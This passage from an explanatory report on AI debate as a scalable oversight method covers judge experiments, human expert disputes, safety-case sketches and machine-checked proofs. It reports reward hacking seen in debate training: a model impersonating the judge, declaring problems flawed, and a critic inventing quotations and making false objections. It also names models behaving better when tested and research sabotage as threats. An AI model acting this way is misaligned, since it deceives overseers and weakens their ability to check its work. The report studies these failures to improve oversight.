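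The estimate is also uncertain. Each set had only 20 questions, and no two models in the experiment were 400 points apart, so the researchers had to extend their trend lines well beyond the data.

Ability at the task may be the wrong thing to measure. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer and argued for it, and a second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed. The weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the answer was right. Neither debater had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

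The table compares these debates with consultancies, in which the judge heard only from the model that proposed the answer. Gains are measured on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last column gives the share of correct post-debate verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate | Judge checked |
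|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 | 53% |

The gap in solving ability does not explain the results. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair were both about nine points apart, but only the Qwen judge benefited. It gained 7.3 points with simpler instructions. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge with by far the widest gap, gained 14 points.

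Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also checked less of the work once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. In Goldman's terms, they shifted from following the argument to relying on the arguer. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but anyone planning to use debate could measure both conditions in advance.

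A very weak judge may be unable to check the debaters' arguments. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 percent before a debate to 47.5 percent after it, while that of GPT-5.2, a much stronger judge, rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. The researchers suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. Their human judges are hard to reconcile with this explanation, since they probably faced the widest gap and still improved. But people and small models differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not vary the gap alone.

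### Training against a weaker judge

In all of these experiments, the debaters were already trained models instructed to argue. Training a model to debate tests the judge harder, because the model can discover the judge's weaknesses over many thousands of attempts. A model that learns to win approval without doing the task properly is reward hacking.

In their 2026 experiment on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues measured how much a critic helps prevent this when the judge does not learn. Without a critic, the model solving the problems peaked at 72.6 percent correct and then got worse. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. When trained on the correct answers, it reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

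The two-point gain is small, and the stability probably matters more. Developers would use debate where they have no correct answers to check against, so they could not tell when the model had peaked and stop training there.

Without a critic, the model learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. With a critic, it mostly avoided these habits, though it still took shortcuts.

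Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to be honest. It sometimes objected to steps that the solution really had skipped, and sometimes quibbled about the wording of the problem. Its word limit didn't prevent this behavior. The limit stopped the critic from winning through length alone, but also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 and had less success. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model solved more problems, but the critic learned to fool the judge with false objections.

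Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. Letting the first model answer the critic restored much of the lost accuracy, bringing it close to what the normal judge had achieved without this extra round. With the normal judge, the extra round made no difference. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that rebuttals hardly ever changed a verdict after the critic's first statement. Rebuttals may matter mainly when the judge, like a layperson, can't check the critic's claims alone.

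In another test, the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever it was. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. Honest human debaters also had trouble convincing judges in OpenAI's physics debates.

The gap in this experiment was modest. The judge could solve 66.7 percent of the problems by itself, eight points below the trained model's best result. Kenton and colleagues warn that people overseeing superhuman AI might face different failures. They add that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case a modest gap would be realistic.

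### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what researchers compare debate with. Three of the experiments with human judges allow both of the usual comparisons:

| Experiment | The judge's disadvantage | Gain over unaided answers | Lead over one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | A hidden story | 28 points | 10 points |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar facts | 16 points | 9 points |
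| Rahman and colleagues | Disputed facts, some with sources | 7 points | 10 points |

Debate's lead over a single adviser is almost the same each time, and it was also ten points in Michael and colleagues' experiment. This may be partly coincidence, and the nine-point lead is small enough to be chance. Debate's gain over unaided answers varies much more. It is largest where the judge received genuine quotations, and there even a single adviser raised accuracy from 60 to 78 percent. In the other two experiments, a single adviser did not help. Much of the benefit in the hidden-story experiments therefore came from seeing the evidence, which a single adviser can also provide.

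The effect of debate also depends on what the judge already knows. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 began with 85.3 percent accuracy, probably because its training data included the facts, so debate could give it little new information. The AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment could not have known the stories' details and began at 48 percent. Programming and mathematics differ from both cases because a model that can't find an answer may still be able to check one.

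Debate's lead over a single adviser also depends on how often the adviser is wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people were right about 84 percent of the time when their adviser argued for the truth and 37 percent when it argued for a falsehood. If they had reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would have matched debate's 70 percent once the adviser was right about seven times in ten. With an adviser that was right nine times in ten, they would have scored 79 percent, better than with debate. But they would still have been wrong in most of the cases where the adviser argued for a falsehood, which are the cases oversight is meant to catch.

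## How far human expert disputes predict AI debate

People judged the trials, cabinet disputes and most of the experiments, and people would also supervise many AI debates, but the debaters would be different. Comparing AI debaters with human experts feature by feature shows which parts of the human record are likely to carry over.

### Where AI debaters have an advantage

Human opponents are often unevenly matched. One side may have a bigger budget, a better coach or, like Curtis in 1920, a better speaking style. Developers can avoid this by having two copies of one model debate each other. The judge then can't be misled by a difference in talent or learn anything from it, so Goldman's inference from better performance to greater expertise no longer works. The contest can still be uneven if the debaters have different roles. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the same model proposed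 solutions and criticised them, yet the critic won almost every time until the researchers limited how much it could write.

Developers can also train debaters only on questions that have answers. The science court's supporters, by contrast, worked on live controversies in which much of the data was missing, and a trial court has to decide whatever dispute the parties bring. Choosing the questions helps only if what the debaters learn carries over to the questions people later need answered.

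AI debaters also get far more practice. An expert witness may testify a few dozen times in a career, while a model in training can argue many thousands of times and learn from every verdict. Honest debaters in OpenAI's physics experiments often knew the answer but couldn't explain it to a layperson, and practice might fix that. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate as debaters trained to win, although nobody told the debaters which answers were right. Judges did not improve in the same way when a lone adviser was trained instead. But these debaters had information that the judge lacked, so the result may not apply when the debaters have more expertise than the judge.

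Another advantage is that developers can question copies of a debater separately. Courts do something similar when they keep witnesses out of the room while others testify, but they can't erase what a witness already knows. The OpenAI team thought this kind of cross-examination helped, but *Cognitive Science*, a list of research problems from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that more recent debates between people have not used it and asks whether anyone can replicate the benefit.

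Finally, a model has no career to protect, so it could concede a lost point immediately. An expert who backs down in public may lose clients or standing, and Soviet geneticists risked prison. But training can put similar pressure on a model, because a debater that concedes loses its reward. Kenton and colleagues' critic often conceded early in training but rarely later.

### Where AI debaters make judging harder

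The expertise gap could be much wider in AI debate than in human disputes. A doctor was once a beginner and shares most of a patient's everyday knowledge, but an AI system may know things that no person has ever known. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier work in which people seemed to supervise AI systems successfully with simple methods. It concluded that the people had probably been helped by knowing things the systems didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

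Training also rewards debaters for whatever persuades the judge. Courts have a milder version of this problem because lawyers look for convincing witnesses but choose from only a handful of people, while training tries thousands of variations. Kenton and colleagues write that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters, for example with word limits.

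Two copies of a model share their blind spots as well as their skill, so a debate between them can at best bring out what the model already knows. In their 1920 debate, Shapley trusted van Maanen's measurements of rotating spirals and Curtis doubted them. If Curtis had trusted them too, neither debater would have challenged them, and the audience would have had no reason to doubt them.

Judges that are copies of one model have the same weakness. In Carro and colleagues' panels of seven copies, outnumbered judges abandoned correct answers 16.5 percent of the time and corrected wrong ones only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personalities, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. Using different models as debaters might also reduce shared blind spots, but then one debater might be better at arguing.

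Reputation is little help to the judge of an AI debate. Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence, but two copies of the same model share a track record, so the judge can't use it to tell which copy is right. The record can still help the judge decide how far to trust the model in general, and developers can build one quickly by testing the model on thousands of questions. But a new version may replace the model within months, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

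The human record is therefore more useful for predicting how judges will behave than how debaters will. Mock jurors who relied on credentials when the testimony became technical would probably look for similar shortcuts with AI debaters. How often honest human experts win is much weaker evidence about AI debate, because the developers' rules and training will shape how AI systems argue.

### Can the judge ever understand?

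Critics of debate argue that some concepts would take too long to explain to the judge. One critic imagines a time traveller who has to convince someone in 1800 that he played an online video game that morning, while an equally clever opponent denies it. The listener has never heard of computers or power stations, and every explanation relies on other ideas that are just as unfamiliar.

Defenders reply that the listener doesn't have to understand the whole explanation. The opponent has to choose one point to attack, such as the claim that electricity can power a machine, and the dispute narrows to a point the listener can test. The explanation might branch into 2¹⁰⁰⁰ points, but a single path through it would have only about 1,000 steps. The critic accepted this reply.

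They agreed less about a case in which both debaters know that accepted physics is wrong. The honest debater has to introduce a new theory, while the dishonest debater only has to sound reasonable to a judge who believes the old one. The defender conceded that the dishonest debater would have the advantage in a short debate. In a longer one, the honest debater could start by showing where the old theory fails. The history of continental drift suggests that this can take decades, since matching fossils and rocks left most American geologists unpersuaded for that long.

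Another critic imagined an inventor who tells a company's boss that a box will produce electricity forever. An engineer objects that perpetual motion is impossible, but the boss doesn't know why. The inventor plugs a device into the box, the device runs, and the boss is impressed. A defender of debate suggested breaking the engineer's objection into smaller claims, such as "nobody can create energy", and then into claims about particular experiments. The critic answered that no practical number of experiments could establish such a general law for someone who didn't already understand ideas like energy.

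The defender's main reply was that developers could keep the gap small by using each generation of trusted AI systems to help judge the next. The defender also didn't expect any concept to be beyond a judge who had unlimited time and explanation. This is the universality assumption, which holds that above some threshold of reasoning ability, a mind can eventually understand anything that a more capable mind understands. A dog is presumably below the threshold, so it couldn't judge a debate about quantum physics. If people are above it, every true claim that an AI system can justify has some explanation they could follow, even if it would take a billion years to read, and the debaters only have to find one path through it.

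Even if the universality assumption holds, a judge has only hours to follow an explanation, and the honest debater may not be able to find the useful part of it. Barnes and Christiano's honest argument about an iceberg was already unwieldy, though it involved physics a student can learn. If the argument is obfuscated, neither debater can find the flaw. Keeping each gap small also requires every step to work. If each of ten generations of AI systems had a 95 percent chance of supervising the next one correctly, the whole chain would have only about a 60 percent chance of working.

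*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk by a researcher working with New York University and the AI company Anthropic, proposes a stricter kind of debate in which the judge should end up fully understanding why the answer is right. This requires less trust in the debaters, but the speaker admits that the method fails when even the simplest correct argument is too complex for any human judge.

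An experiment could test much of this disagreement. The talk describes multiple-choice science questions that specialists can answer but that scientists from other fields mostly get wrong, even after searching online for half an hour or more. Researchers could show judges with different amounts of scientific knowledge debates about these questions, lasting ten minutes, an hour or several days. If the defenders are right, judges who know less should need longer but keep improving until they are nearly as accurate as the specialists. If the critics are right, these judges' accuracy should level off well below that level, however long they have.

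The researchers would also need to record the last point in each debate. If judges misjudge it, the debaters have not reached anything the judges can check, and more explanation might help. If the honest debater never finds the opponent's mistake, better judges won't help. Even so, debates on questions that specialists can answer can't show what happens with ideas that no person understands. Mathematics may offer a way to test that. Computers can now confirm proofs that nobody has read, so researchers would have a known answer for debates about individual steps.

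### Designing debates around the judge

Several findings suggest ways to make the judge's task easier, though few of these have had a proper test:

| Design | Finding that supports it | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Steer debates to points the judge can check | AI judges benefited when they checked the critic's claims | Partly |
| Use near-expert judges | Mock jurors missed flaws in studies that scientific training should reveal | No |
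| Use juries | Majorities of three people did slightly better than individuals | Yes, on a small scale |
| Let judges abstain | Confident judges were right more often | Only by reanalysing finished debates |
| Audit a sample against known answers | Debate helped some pairs of models and not others | Only on the pairs that suggested it |

Debaters could support their claims with things the judge can test, such as a quotation or code the judge can run. Rules could also let debaters block claims that people are especially likely to misjudge. The best evidence for relying on checkable points comes from Elasky and colleagues. In the three pairs of models that benefited from debate, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often after a debate than after a consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often. This is useful for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches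 the model to repeat it.

Near-expert judges would probably overlook fewer mistakes than laypeople, but nobody seems to have compared the two groups on the same debates. Irving and Askell suggest in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that some people may be "superjudges", the counterparts of superforecasters. Developers could find superjudges by testing people on questions with known answers, or train others to match them. Both methods depend on judging skill carrying over to unfamiliar subjects, which researchers have yet to establish.

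Juries help most when their members make different mistakes, so a jury of varied people or models is better than a larger jury of similar ones. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that human jurors do not need to discuss the debate before voting.

Letting judges abstain would change what a debater has to do to win. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* argues that a judge should stay at 50 percent even when one debater has clearly done better, unless that debater has also given fully satisfactory evidence. In the New York University debates about hidden stories, judges were right about 84 percent of the time and confidently wrong 6 or 7 percent of the time, so they had some doubt in more than half of their mistakes. Irving and Askell point out that delay is usually a safe choice when a decision might be catastrophic.

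However, abstention can leave most questions unanswered. Carro and colleagues' most confident judges were right 75 percent of the time but gave only 27.6 percent of the verdicts. Keeping only their verdicts would leave about 21 right and 7 wrong out of every 100, and would discard the rest, which were right about 56 percent of the time. A losing debater would also have a reason to confuse the judge into abstaining. These experiments didn't test that, because the debaters gained nothing from an abstention.

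Before relying on debate, developers could use questions with known answers to test for the two conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified. They could also check a random sample of verdicts. If 300 verdicts contained no mistakes, developers could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 1 percent for questions of that kind.

An audit can miss mistakes if trained debaters lead judges to unusual questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that developers can see which questions the debates end on, so they could draw the audit sample from those. On the hardest questions, however, even a larger team's answers would not be known to be correct.

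### What a safety case would require of judges

In a safety case, a developer argues from evidence that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what such an argument would need for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system is slightly more capable than people, runs in a data centre with no outside connection, and returns something like a research paper. The main danger they consider is that it sabotages the research by producing false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

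1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A system that plays this well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. Its error rate stays low during use, because training continues.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

Human judgment matters most for the second claim. People would judge only some of the debates, and a model would learn to imitate their verdicts. The developer would therefore have to show that the model imitates people accurately and that their systematic error is small, though nobody yet knows how small it has to be. The model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment to help the system in training. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judges in trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. On other subjects, researchers could only check whether the verdicts look reasonable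 or show familiar biases.

The word "systematic" matters because random mistakes should average out over training. An accuracy of about 60 percent, as in Carro and colleagues' debates, could come from either kind of mistake. If 60 percent of people would judge each debate correctly, a majority of 101 independent judges would be right about 98 percent of the time. But if nearly everyone gets the same 60 percent of debates right and the other 40 percent wrong, extra judges won't help, and training will reward the wrong answer in two debates out of five. Carro and colleagues had only 72 juries of three, too few to settle which case is closer to the truth. To find out, researchers would have to show each debate to dozens of people.

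The fourth claim allows for some mistakes. If 1 percent of the system's actions are bad, it will take about ten bad actions in every 1,000. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the system would make each one as harmful as possible. Over 1,000 actions, the claim might hold if successful sabotage took 50 bad actions, but not if it took five. It would fail wherever one mistake could cause a disaster, so the sketch excludes those settings.

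Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts to achieve, and describe the whole argument as "not strong with current techniques". They also worry that some of what researchers know, such as which experiments are worth running, comes from long experience and is hard to defend step by step. Their preferred procedure, prover-estimator debate, doesn't stop a debater from using a word differently in different parts of an argument, which is how a dishonest debater misled judges about the iceberg. UK AISI lists testing this procedure with people as future work.

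*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI researchers for mostly using safety cases to justify finished systems, whereas engineers in other safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues' sketch, because it includes continued training and checks during use.

### When a computer can check the answer

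In some fields, a computer can check a claim, so nobody has to weigh the arguments. On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge had worked with the AI model Claude and released only a four-page note and code for Lean, a system that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The code is 17 million lines long and would take 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day.

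Mathematicians accepted the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they had to confirm four things:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The code proves that exact statement.
- The proof is valid, according to several separate checking programs.

Computers did nearly all of this work, but people had to confirm what the formal statement meant. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. Other mathematicians still have to trust those experts and the checking programs. But different people wrote several of the programs in different programming languages, so agreement among the programs is the kind of independent evidence Goldman thinks should count.

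The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians can't check every result they need, so they tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. With a machine-checked proof, they can rely on the result no matter who produced it. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) says that a person still has to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, which is much less work than following every line of the proof. People can still get this part wrong, and debate might help, because an opponent could point out a case where the formal statement differs from the intended one.

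Most disputed questions have no such checker, because someone would first have to put them in formal terms. To prove that aspartame is safe, for instance, people would have to agree on a dose, a list of harms and an acceptable level of risk. A computer could then check whether the conclusion followed from the rat studies, but not whether the researchers had counted the tumours correctly or whether results in rats apply to people. In the Rootclaim debate, a computer could have checked everyone's multiplication, but it could not have settled whether the market cases should change the odds by a factor of 2 or 4,000.

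Even a question that is easy to formalise can be formalised incorrectly. Someone who put the iceberg puzzle into Lean but forgot the air outside the iceberg could produce a valid proof that the water level drops.
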